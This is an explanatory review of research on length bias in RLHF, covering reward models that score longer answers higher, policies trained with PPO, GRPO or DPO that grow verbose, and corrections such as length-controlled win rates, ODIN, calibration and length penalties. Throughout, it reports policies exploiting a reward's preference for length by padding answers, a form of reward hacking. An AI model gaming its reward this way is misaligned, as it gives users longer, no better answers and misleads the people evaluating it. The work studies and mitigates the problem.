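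People sometimes choose the shorter answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a reward model test built from votes on Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The test uses only pairs in which the voter chose one answer over another that was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted.

Language models that act as judges can also favor length. Zhao and colleagues treat this bias as well documented and evaluated their policies with a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that statistically adjusts for length. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), people and a model judge largely agreed in their rankings of seven models, except that people marked down one very wordy model. Model judges don't always prefer longer text, however. In a summarization test in *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 preferred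 a policy that wrote short summaries over one whose summaries were four times as long, by 58 percent to 42.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't show how much of the preference is justified. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, many different rewards fit the same comparisons equally well, however large the dataset. If longer answers tend to be more thorough, a reward for length and a reward for thoroughness can predict the same votes. The two rewards score long answers with little content differently. Such answers may be rare in the data, but a policy can learn to write them.

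### From a small lean to a large one

Researchers had noticed before 2023 that RLHF made answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as an artifact of PPO, the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced the growth to the reward model. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT consists of human judgments on long answers to open questions. Stack pairs answers from the Stack Exchange technical forums and counts the one with more upvotes as the winner. RLCD uses no human judges. A model writes one answer normally and another under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the normal answer counts as the winner.

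| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the longer answer wins in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
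| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The correlations between reward score and answer length come from sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so they don't arise merely because some questions need longer answers. On WebGPT, the longer answer won only 56 percent of the comparisons, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

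To explain this jump, the researchers tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair over several rounds of training. For most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close, which suggests that the model had learned little from them. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently, the longer answer was labeled as better. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. Length seems to have been one of the few patterns the model could learn easily, so its scores depended on length far more than the labels did.

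The WebGPT reward model matched the human choice 61.5 percent of the time, only about six points more often than always choosing the longer answer would. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was slightly more accurate.

Training the policies on these rewards made their answers longer on all three datasets, and more than twice as long on WebGPT. One WebGPT question asks why adults don't roll out of bed. Before training, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards it wrote seven sentences, adding that moving while asleep is uncomfortable, that a fall could hurt, that some people choose to lie still and that certain medical conditions cause movement at night. It concluded that staying in bed is "mostly a matter of choice and comfort", which is hard to reconcile with the muscle control it had started from.

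To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. On Stack, about half of the gain occurred within bins, perhaps because answers there were already near the maximum length.

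On WebGPT and Stack, the old and new answers overlapped little in length, which makes the comparison within bins less reliable, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as strong. The share not due to length rose to 15 percent on WebGPT and 57 percent on Stack, and fell to 19 percent on RLCD. The method also counts any change that comes with added length as an effect of length, so it can't distinguish an answer that gained a useful second reason from one that gained padding.

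### A reward that only counts tokens

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

An answer of exactly *L* tokens scores 1, and an answer half or one and a half times that length scores 0.5. The target *L* was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, all above the starting model's averages.

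Simulated judges built from OpenAI models compared each trained policy with the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset. Policies trained only on length won 56, 59 and 64 percent of these comparisons on the three datasets, while policies trained on the learned rewards won 58, 58 and 63 percent. By this measure, reward models trained on tens of thousands of preference comparisons produced policies no better than those trained only on length.

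The judges didn't simply choose the longer text, though. The longest of eight answers from the untrained starting model won only 48 percent of the time on WebGPT and 52 percent on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those of the policies trained on length. On RLCD, dropping the KL penalty made the length-trained policy's answers much longer but cut its win rate from 64 to 51 percent.

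The researchers suggest that the penalty blocks padding such as repetition, so the policy has to reach the target by describing more. If so, some of the added length was useful. On WebGPT, the learned reward seems to have increased length well beyond what was useful. The policy trained on it wrote 230 tokens on average, against 118 for the policy trained on length, for almost the same win rate.

### How much a policy grows

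Shen and colleagues found a weaker correlation in the same year. They used a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons to score 4,000 answers from a fine-tuned model, and longer answers tended to score higher. The coefficients they report for three models are modest (0.39 for BLOOMZ, 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca), although they describe the correlation as strong.

Training with PPO lengthened answers to Anthropic's prompts by about 2 percent for BLOOMZ, 7 percent for LLaMA and 34 percent for Alpaca, the model with the weakest correlation. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the earlier calculation, in which the correlation alone doesn't determine how much answers lengthen.

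The bonus for each extra token can also depend on how long the answer already is. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to the relation between length and reward in two reward models of their own. Reward rose steadily with length among short answers, leveled off among longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. A policy that starts out writing short answers therefore has more to gain from each added sentence than one that already writes long ones.

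In their summarization test, Shen and colleagues trained one policy with a KL penalty of strength 0.05 and another with none. The average summary was 51 units long with the penalty and 220 without it. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries in this experiment, so by its judgment the policy without a penalty wrote summaries that were worse as well as longer.

### Changing one ingredient at a time

A correlation between reward and length doesn't prove that the reward made the policy's answers longer, since other parts of training could lengthen them, such as the division by length in common PPO implementations. Researchers can test the reward's role by training with a different reward.

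Singhal and colleagues also used PPO to train a policy on a reward model for harmlessness, which was itself trained on Anthropic data. The reward model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because a brief refusal is often the safest reply. The policy's answers did not get longer, so PPO alone doesn't cause longer answers. A separate reward model isn't necessary for answers to get longer either, since DPO doesn't use one and still raised the average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack.

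The researchers also removed comparison pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones at each size of length difference, then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, which shows that the imbalance in the data had caused most of the correlation on those two datasets. On RLCD, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. A reward model can therefore favor length even when longer answers don't win more often overall.

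Later experiments with GRPO support the same conclusion. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained on one reward model was writing the maximum of 1,024 tokens by step 60. People marked this wordy policy down, so much of the extra length was verbosity. With a different reward model, PrefBERT, the reward kept rising but was less closely tied to length, and people rated the resulting policy best among the models of that size.

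Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, report a similar comparison on a larger model. Their company, T-Tech, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to serve more than 200 internal applications. They tried two reward models in the same GRPO pipeline. One had learned from general comparisons, while the other had also learned from comparisons of answers to the company's own requests.

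| Trained with | Tokens, company requests | Score, company requests | Tokens, public benchmark | Score, public benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 286 | 70.73 | 1,261 | 95.26 |
| Reward model with company data | 362 | 68.58 | 1,261 | 93.51 |

The reward model with company data made answers to company requests 27 percent longer and slightly worse. On the public benchmark, the two policies' answers had the same average length. Tsymboi and colleagues suspect that this reward model had learned superficial features of style from the company's comparisons. If they are right, a length bias can be limited to the kinds of requests that produced it, and a general test would not detect it.

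These experiments are strong evidence that the reward affects length, at least for the models and data involved. They are weaker evidence of how much of the added length is verbosity, since model judges may score padding highly too. The human ratings of the 3-billion-parameter policy are better evidence of that, because people read the long answers and liked them less.

### Reward models in 2026

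Developers have known about length bias for years, and many now choose their comparisons to avoid it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the bias persists in five reward models. One is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the language model DeBERTa. The other four are recent models from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), trained on data selected to remove a preference for verbosity.

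The test uses grade-school mathematics problems, whose solutions can be made longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, the researchers collected a correct and an incorrect solution from Llama 3.1 8B, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution to be much more verbose while keeping the answer, which raised its average length to 477 words. The reward model scored all three solutions. If its scores depended only on correctness, the original and verbose correct solutions would outscore the incorrect one equally often.

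| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Verbose correct answer beats wrong one | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

When the two solutions were about equally long, the DeBERTa model's accuracy was no better than chance. With the verbose version, its accuracy rose to 84 percent even though the mathematics was the same, so the model was evidently rewarding the extra text.

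The four newer models all erred in the opposite direction, recognizing the correct answer less often when it was verbose. The AllenAI model scored a wrong answer of ordinary length higher than a correct but verbose one 44 percent of the time. Fein and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove the old bias can overcorrect.

Because the problem and final answer stay fixed, any change in score must come from the rewrite. But the rewrite adds repetition and new wording as well as length, and an 8-billion-parameter model may muddle a step while rewriting, in which case a lower score would be partly deserved. Some penalty for tripling the length of a simple solution is also reasonable, but a penalty large enough to rank a wrong answer above a correct one is harder to defend.

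The newer models don't penalize length everywhere. Fein and colleagues also had a small model write 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended AlpacaEval prompts and measured the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt. The correlation was 0.17 for DeBERTa, between 0.07 and 0.13 for the Skywork models, and −0.06 for the AllenAI model, so the Skywork models slightly favor longer answers to open-ended requests. These correlations are all far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured, although the two studies used different prompts and different models to write the answers.

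Correlations look larger when researchers pool answers to different prompts. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the pooled figures were 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer models. Pooling mixes any bias with differences between prompts, so these figures are less useful for predicting which of several answers to the same prompt will score highest. Training depends on that ranking, since methods such as GRPO compare answers to the same prompt.

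*PIKA* (2025), which presents a synthetic training dataset, used a reward model to choose among five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were only 7.5 percent longer than the rejected ones, but the longest candidate won 30.8 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. The paper concludes that length wasn't the dominant factor, which seems fair. Still, the earlier calculations show how a weak KL penalty can turn even a small preference for length into a large change in the policy.

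Fein and colleagues tested reward models but did not train policies on them, so their results don't show how long the resulting answers would be. The training experiments used policies with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers could choose the reward and often inspect the comparisons behind it. The companies that make the leading commercial models keep their comparisons and reward models private. Outsiders can't assume that these reward models favor length, because a developer that worked hard to remove that bias may have ended up with a reward model that penalizes length.

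## Experiments with rewards for correct answers

Answers can also get longer when the reward does not depend on length or style. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers in the required format, yet its responses grew steadily longer during training. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave the same 500 mathematics questions to this model and to its starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Correct responses averaged 621 characters before training and 4,965 afterwards, while the average for incorrect ones rose from 1,039 to 8,206.

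Researchers have proposed two explanations. One is that longer reasoning produces more correct answers. A policy that works in steps, checks them and tries another approach when one fails earns the reward more often, so training reinforces the extra steps. The other is that GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so it penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one.

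If length helps, right answers should grow too, and limiting length should reduce accuracy. The division alone should lengthen wrong answers and shorten right ones. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero both grew about eightfold, so the division can't be the whole cause. Wrong answers were about 1.7 times as long as right ones, but they already were before training. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that harder questions need more work and produce more errors.

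### Removing the division by length

In March 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and rewarded only correct answers. They tested the trained models on five mathematics benchmarks.

Responses got longer under both rules while the reward was rising. When the reward began to rise more slowly, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO maintained accuracy and its wrong answers were substantially shorter. A second comparison, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, gave a similar result.

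Both explanations seem partly right. Dividing by response length can't explain the early growth, which also occurred without it. The later growth, which brought little extra reward, mostly depended on the training rule. However, the experiment changed two things at once, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) compared two averaging rules, changing nothing else. One divided each answer's contribution by its length, and the other gave every token in the group equal weight. Under the first rule, wrong answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base became much longer than right ones, and training was unstable. A model that had already learned long reasoning by imitation trained stably under the same rule. Dividing by length gives tokens very unequal weights only when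 answer lengths are very unequal, and this model's answers to a single question varied less in length, with a standard deviation of 45 percent of the mean, compared with 110 percent for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

### Learning from wrong answers

Samineni and colleagues instead removed the wrong answers from training. They used Countdown, a task in which a model combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B only to imitate its own correct answers, a second to also make its wrong answers less probable, and a third with GRPO.

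When the model was trained only on correct answers, response length stayed roughly constant. In the other two runs, correct answers grew slightly longer, while wrong ones first shrank and then grew substantially. Samineni and colleagues take this as evidence that the training rule causes the growth. But removing wrong answers also removes information about which approaches fail. The model trained only on correct answers solved 53.6 percent of the test problems, compared with 65.9 percent for the one trained on both kinds and 71.4 percent for GRPO. This loss didn't occur with a smaller model, for which training only on correct answers gave the highest accuracy of the three methods.

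An experiment in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* helps separate the effect of learning from wrong answers from the effect of dividing by response length. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only its right answers or only its wrong ones, then tested each policy with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. On AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, the lower limit reduced the score of the policy trained on wrong answers by 4.8 points and that of the other policy by 2.4. A bigger drop suggests that more correct solutions needed over 8,192 tokens. When the researchers repeated the training without the length bias that the division introduces, the drops were 4.2 and 2.6 points. Most of the gap remained, so learning from wrong answers may also lengthen reasoning for other reasons.

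The difficulty of the training questions also affects response length. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, trained a model that reads images and text on geometry problems. Training only on hard problems made responses much longer and barely improved accuracy, while training only on easy ones made them shorter and more accurate. Both explanations predict the difference in length. Hard problems need more steps, and they also lead to more wrong answers, for which the division weakens the penalty.

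*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses grew longer even on questions the model always gets right, in both the training and test sets. Neither explanation above directly predicts this, since those questions contribute nothing to training. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin another round of checking, became more common on easy questions as well as hard ones. The paper concludes that habits learned on hard questions spread to easy ones.

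*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar growth in a trillion-parameter model on questions it had already solved, and calls this "length inertia". Of all the growth in these experiments, this comes closest to verbosity, because the model could already answer correctly with shorter responses.

### When removing the bias lengthens answers

Correcting a length bias doesn't always shorten answers. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained two Qwen models on mathematics using GSPO, both with and without their correction for the method's hidden division by length. They tested the trained models on AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition.

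| Model and training rule | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, corrected | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The uncorrected rule kept answers shorter. With the correction, they were 1.5 to 1.6 times as long and more accurate, which supports the view that longer reasoning leads to more right answers. But the correction also gives more weight to questions with long answers, which tend to be the harder ones, and some of the improvement may come from that shift.

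Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division by length to restrain growth, whereas Tang and colleagues left it out of the first stage of training their trillion-parameter model to encourage longer reasoning. The model's solutions became excessively long and repetitive. Tang and colleagues then took the shortest correct solution to each question, had the model remove redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the results. They restored the division in the next stage to keep length under control.

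The two findings are compatible if the model was usually right by then, since the division favors shorter right answers. But Tang and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty at that stage, so we can't tell from their experience what effect the division had on its own.

Responses can also get shorter without any length penalty. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response of two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters became shorter during training on programming tasks. Some of the models' early attempts had been repetitive or had run out of tokens before reaching an answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that plain GRPO reduced responses to almost nothing on questions about sound.

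*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested rewards based on the probability the model assigned to the reference answer after its own reasoning. On tasks without checkable answers, the reasoning shrank to about 10 tokens and did not grow longer again. Rewards for correct answers therefore don't always lengthen reasoning. The effect depends on the task, the starting model and the training rule.

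### The most accurate length

Longer reasoning may help only up to a certain length. Nohara and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics, and one of them on programming as well. They varied the length penalty to obtain policies with different average output lengths, then compared the policies' accuracy.

In most settings, accuracy rose with length and then leveled off or fell. This was clearest for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best policy scored 24.7 percent using about 6,600 tokens, while the policy trained without a penalty scored 19.5 percent using over 12,000. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, both Qwen3 models kept improving with length, and the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 13.3 to 21.5 percent. The best length therefore depends on the difficulty of the question.

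The decline remained when Nohara and colleagues doubled the token limit for one model, so answers hitting the limit were not its only cause. They then sampled each problem many times and found that the most common answer kept getting more accurate as length increased, even where the average sample did not.

For example, suppose a model answers each of two problems ten times. With short reasoning, it gets the first right nine times and the second right three times, but four of its wrong answers to the second are the same. It is right in 60 percent of samples, but its most common answer is right only for the first problem. With long reasoning, it gets the first right six times and the second right five times, and its wrong answers vary. Its accuracy per sample falls to 55 percent, but its most common answer is right for both problems. A user who asks once gets a single sample, so long reasoning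 makes a correct answer slightly less likely.

A reward for correctness doesn't favor answers longer than the length at which accuracy peaks, yet the Qwen3-4B-Base policy trained without a length penalty exceeded that length. Its training didn't normalize by answer length, so the bias from that normalization can't explain the excess. *Anti-Length Shift* suggests that habits learned on hard training questions may have carried over to other problems.

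### Penalties for long reasoning

Developers can charge for length directly. A simple version, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, charges only correct answers:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma\,|o| & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where |*o*| is the number of tokens and γ is small. If the penalty also applied to wrong answers, a short wrong answer would score higher than a long one. On a problem that the policy can't yet solve, training would then favor giving up quickly.

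*Think Dense, Not Long* warns that adding such a penalty often lowers accuracy, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the question. GRPO's arithmetic shows one way this can happen. Suppose γ is 0.00001 and a policy solves an easy question four times, twice in 1,000 tokens and twice in 2,000. The rewards are 0.99 and 0.98, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 for the short answers and −1 for the long ones. Training then makes the two long answers less likely, as strongly as if they were wrong. If two other attempts had failed in place of one short and one long success, the remaining successes would have advantages of about 1.01 and 0.99, and the penalty would have little effect.

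Several methods try to control where the penalty falls:

- Adaptive Length Penalty, one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues tested, multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts that succeed. With 16 attempts, a question solved every time carries 16 times the penalty per token of a question solved once.
- DRPO, another method in their comparison, weights correct answers only against each other. Shorter ones count for more, but training never pushes a correct answer down.
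- *ERR+* (2026) compares each answer's length with the group average. Short correct answers earn a bonus, while short wrong ones earn nothing extra and long wrong ones lose reward.
- *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) splits the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. It rewards length if the longer half is more accurate and penalizes it if the shorter half is.

Mu and colleagues applied a reward for shorter responses only to questions that the model answered correctly at least 75 percent of the time. Before this training, DeepScaleR-1.5B averaged 6,057 tokens and 62.8 percent accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. With a training limit of 8,192 tokens, the reward cut the average length by 26 percent, to 4,492 tokens, and accuracy stayed close to the original. However, the researchers had chosen versions of the model that lost no more than a point on a separate set of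 200 problems, and longer training hurt performance.

With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the length reward shortened responses by 20 percent and lowered accuracy by 2.1 points. Most of that loss came from the easier tests. On MATH-500, where the original model scored 87.3 percent, responses became 40 percent shorter and accuracy fell by 3.7 points. On AIME 2024, responses became 11 percent shorter and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The penalty mainly affected easy questions, as intended, but some of the reasoning it removed there had been useful.

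Xiao and colleagues report larger token savings without a loss of accuracy. Their method used 33 to 67 percent fewer tokens than earlier models trained for long visual reasoning, and it improved accuracy over its base model by more than 10 percent in relative terms. It combined a length reward with a changing mix of questions and a KL penalty that varied with difficulty, so the length reward accounts for only part of these gains. In a simpler test on geometry problems, they rewarded correct answers for being either longer or shorter. This changed the length of the answers greatly but had little effect on accuracy, which suggests that much of the reasoning on those problems was unnecessary.

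Training only on short answers is less reliable. Nohara and colleagues tried a published method that samples 16 answers and learns from the shortest 8, but response length increased more than it did without the method. They suspect that the method discards long failed answers, so training never makes them less likely.

### Hidden reasoning and the answer a user reads

Most of these experiments measure the length of the whole output, but a user may read only the end of it. Reasoning models typically write their reasoning first, then a marker, then the answer, and many chat products hide or collapse the reasoning. Long hidden reasoning takes time and money, but a reader wouldn't find the response verbose if the answer is brief.

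Some penalties apply only to the hidden reasoning. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the reasoning into pieces and credits a piece only if it makes the correct answer more probable than every earlier piece did. A penalty like this can remove useless reasoning without making the final answer shorter.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether training for correctness also lengthens what users read. They trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on different types of prompts and with different rewards, but with the same algorithm and number of prompts. They then gave each version ordinary chat requests from AlpacaEval.

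In this experiment, training with a correctness checker shortened chat answers from the starting model's 668 tokens to between 434 and 440. Training on chat prompts with a learned reward model made chat answers longer than the starting model's.

This is weak evidence about models that reason at length, because the policies' mathematics answers barely grew, which left little growth to carry over. The training also capped responses at 3,072 tokens, far below the lengths in many of the other experiments. None of these studies shows that longer hidden reasoning makes the visible answer longer. A direct test would train a model until its reasoning had grown several times longer, then measure only the length of its visible answers to everyday requests.

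## Experiments that correct a preference reward for length

If a bonus for length in the reward makes answers verbose, removing the bonus should make them shorter without making them worse. Each attempt to correct the reward model therefore also tests whether the bonus causes the verbosity. If answers stayed long, something else, such as the training rule, would have to be lengthening them. If they became shorter and worse, the bonus had probably been rewarding some useful content.

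The crudest correction is to balance the preference comparisons so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues did this, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that on WebGPT it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, when guessing would give 50. That reward model had learned very little apart from length. Later methods try to remove the reward for length while keeping what the reward model learned about other qualities.

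### Correcting the judge as well

A fair test needs a judge that doesn't itself favor long answers. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a GPT-4 model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline, and the chatbot's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Because the judge leans toward longer text, a developer could raise this number just by making the chatbot wordier. In 2024, Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced the length-controlled win rate to prevent this. They fit the judge's choices with a formula much like the Bradley–Terry model:

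$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+\ell+d)}}.$$

Here *m* depends on the chatbot, ℓ on how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and *d* on the request. After all three are fitted, setting ℓ to zero gives an estimate of how often the chatbot would win if the answers were equally long. For example, if *m* and *d* are zero and ℓ is 0.6, the chatbot's win rate is 65 percent before the correction and 50 percent after it.

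In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared AlpacaEval rankings, with and without length control, to rankings from human votes on Arena. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.93 to 0.98 for an early Arena ranking, and from 0.94 to 0.95 for a later one that covered more chatbots.

The correction is incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model's length-controlled win rate still varied from 23 to 29 percent when researchers changed only the length they asked it to write. The formula also can't separate a judge's preference for length from the value of what a longer answer adds, so it removes credit for both.

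### Separate scores for quality and length

ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, gives a reward model two output layers, a length head and a quality head, that each score an answer. Training fits the sum of the two scores to people's choices. An extra term in the loss pushes the length head's scores to follow length and the quality head's scores to be unrelated to it. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head. If a long answer's total score is 0.8 higher than a short answer's, and the length head accounts for 0.5 of that, the policy is trained on the remaining 0.3.

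In the original ODIN experiments, the quality head's correlation with length fell to nearly zero with little loss of accuracy. Policies trained on the quality head outscored ordinary ones at the same answer length. Two other teams rebuilt ODIN and found no such advantage, though one may not have rebuilt it successfully.

### Calibration after training

Huang and colleagues correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. They treat each score as the sum of the answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. To estimate the bonus, they collect scores for many answers and fit a smooth curve of reward against length, in which each point depends mostly on answers of similar length. They then subtract the curve:

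$$\hat r(x) = r(x) - \bar r(|x|),$$

where *r* is the original score of answer *x*, |*x*| its length in characters and *r̄* the height of the curve at that length. For example, a 1,500-character answer with a score of 3.0 seems better than a 600-character answer with 2.6. If answers of those lengths typically score 2.8 and 2.1, the corrected scores are 0.2 and 0.5, and the short answer wins.

To see how this affects a policy, the researchers took five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, scored them, and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for DPO. They did this with the original scores, with a flat penalty of 0.001 per character, and with the calibrated scores. All results below use the same reward model.

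| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original reward | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Flat penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Calibrated reward | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, before DPO | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| Original reward | 62.8% | 2,365 | 58.9 |
| Flat penalty | 67.5% | 1,491 | 60.5 |
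| Calibrated reward | 69.5% | 1,798 | 60.8 |

Only the scores changed between runs, so this is close to the ideal test. Calibration removed all of the growth in answer length for Llama and about two thirds of it for Gemma, and the judge rated the shorter answers higher. It also reversed part of the drop in standard benchmark performance that DPO had caused.

The flat penalty did nearly as well here, but it is harder to transfer between reward models because they score on different scales. When the researchers used reward models to rank chatbots, the same penalty had no effect on one reward model and made another less accurate.

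### Adjustment by type of question

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) keep ODIN's length head but multiply its score by a weight that the reward model learns to set for each prompt. Length can then still count toward the reward where the question calls for a long answer. They compared this method with two other repairs by training policies with PPO, all from a model whose answers averaged 198 tokens. GPT-4o then judged each policy against one trained on the uncorrected reward, and the remaining comparisons were ties. Lamparth and colleagues collect the results:

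| Reward used in training | Average tokens | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 261 | – | – |
| Balanced comparisons | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Adjusted by question | 228 | 37% | 28% |

All three repairs shortened the answers, which again suggests that the reward was the cause. But of the three repaired policies, the one with the shortest answers lost most often and the one with the longest did best. Balancing the comparisons made answers much shorter than the starting model's, so it must have removed more than the padding that training had added. Each result comes from a single run, and ODIN might have done better in a comparison at equal length.

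### Pairs that vary length and content separately

Ordinary comparisons mix the effects of length and content. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) created comparisons in which only length or only content changes. They started from 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers.

Suppose a 300-word answer A beat a 150-word answer B. One rewrite, A′, keeps A's content but matches B's length. If a reward model prefers A to B but B to A′, then A won because of its length. The researchers marked a pair as biased if more than half of such rewrites reversed the preference, which happened in 47 percent of pairs. For these pairs, they added a training comparison that labeled B the winner over A′. They also added comparisons that labeled A the winner over A″, a rewrite of the same length with worse content.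 The finished dataset had about 412,000 comparisons.

A 3-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO on the corrected reward model wrote answers 45 percent shorter than one trained on the original. The correction raised the length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat from 19.0 to 37.2 percent. The raw win rate also rose, from 28.5 to 32.6 percent, which is stronger evidence of better answers because a judge tends to favor longer answers when length isn't controlled for.

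The correction raised the reward model's average accuracy on the RewardBench test only from 49 to 51 percent, and guessing would give about 50. On comparisons where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25 to 49 percent. The correction seems to have stopped the model from favoring long answers without teaching it to recognize good ones, so it's unclear why the policy improved so much. Kim and colleagues also trained a policy with their own version of ODIN. Its length-controlled win rate was 12.2 percent, below the starting policy's 17.0, which suggests that something went wrong when they rebuilt the method.

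Almost all of these judgments come from models, but Shen and colleagues also asked people. Their method trains a small extra model to capture the length bonus, then discards that model. People preferred the resulting policy to the uncorrected one 57 percent of the time, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter. In contrast, when Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate of its summaries fell from about 56 to 45 percent at one setting.

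### A penalty that replaced one fault with another

A win rate can miss damage that the judge doesn't check for. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such damage by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on a recent Skywork reward model and subtracting a length penalty:

$$\tilde R = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}.$$

At λ = 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points. The researchers trained four policies for 600 steps at each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8). They then gave every policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each TriviaQA question, the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

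| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
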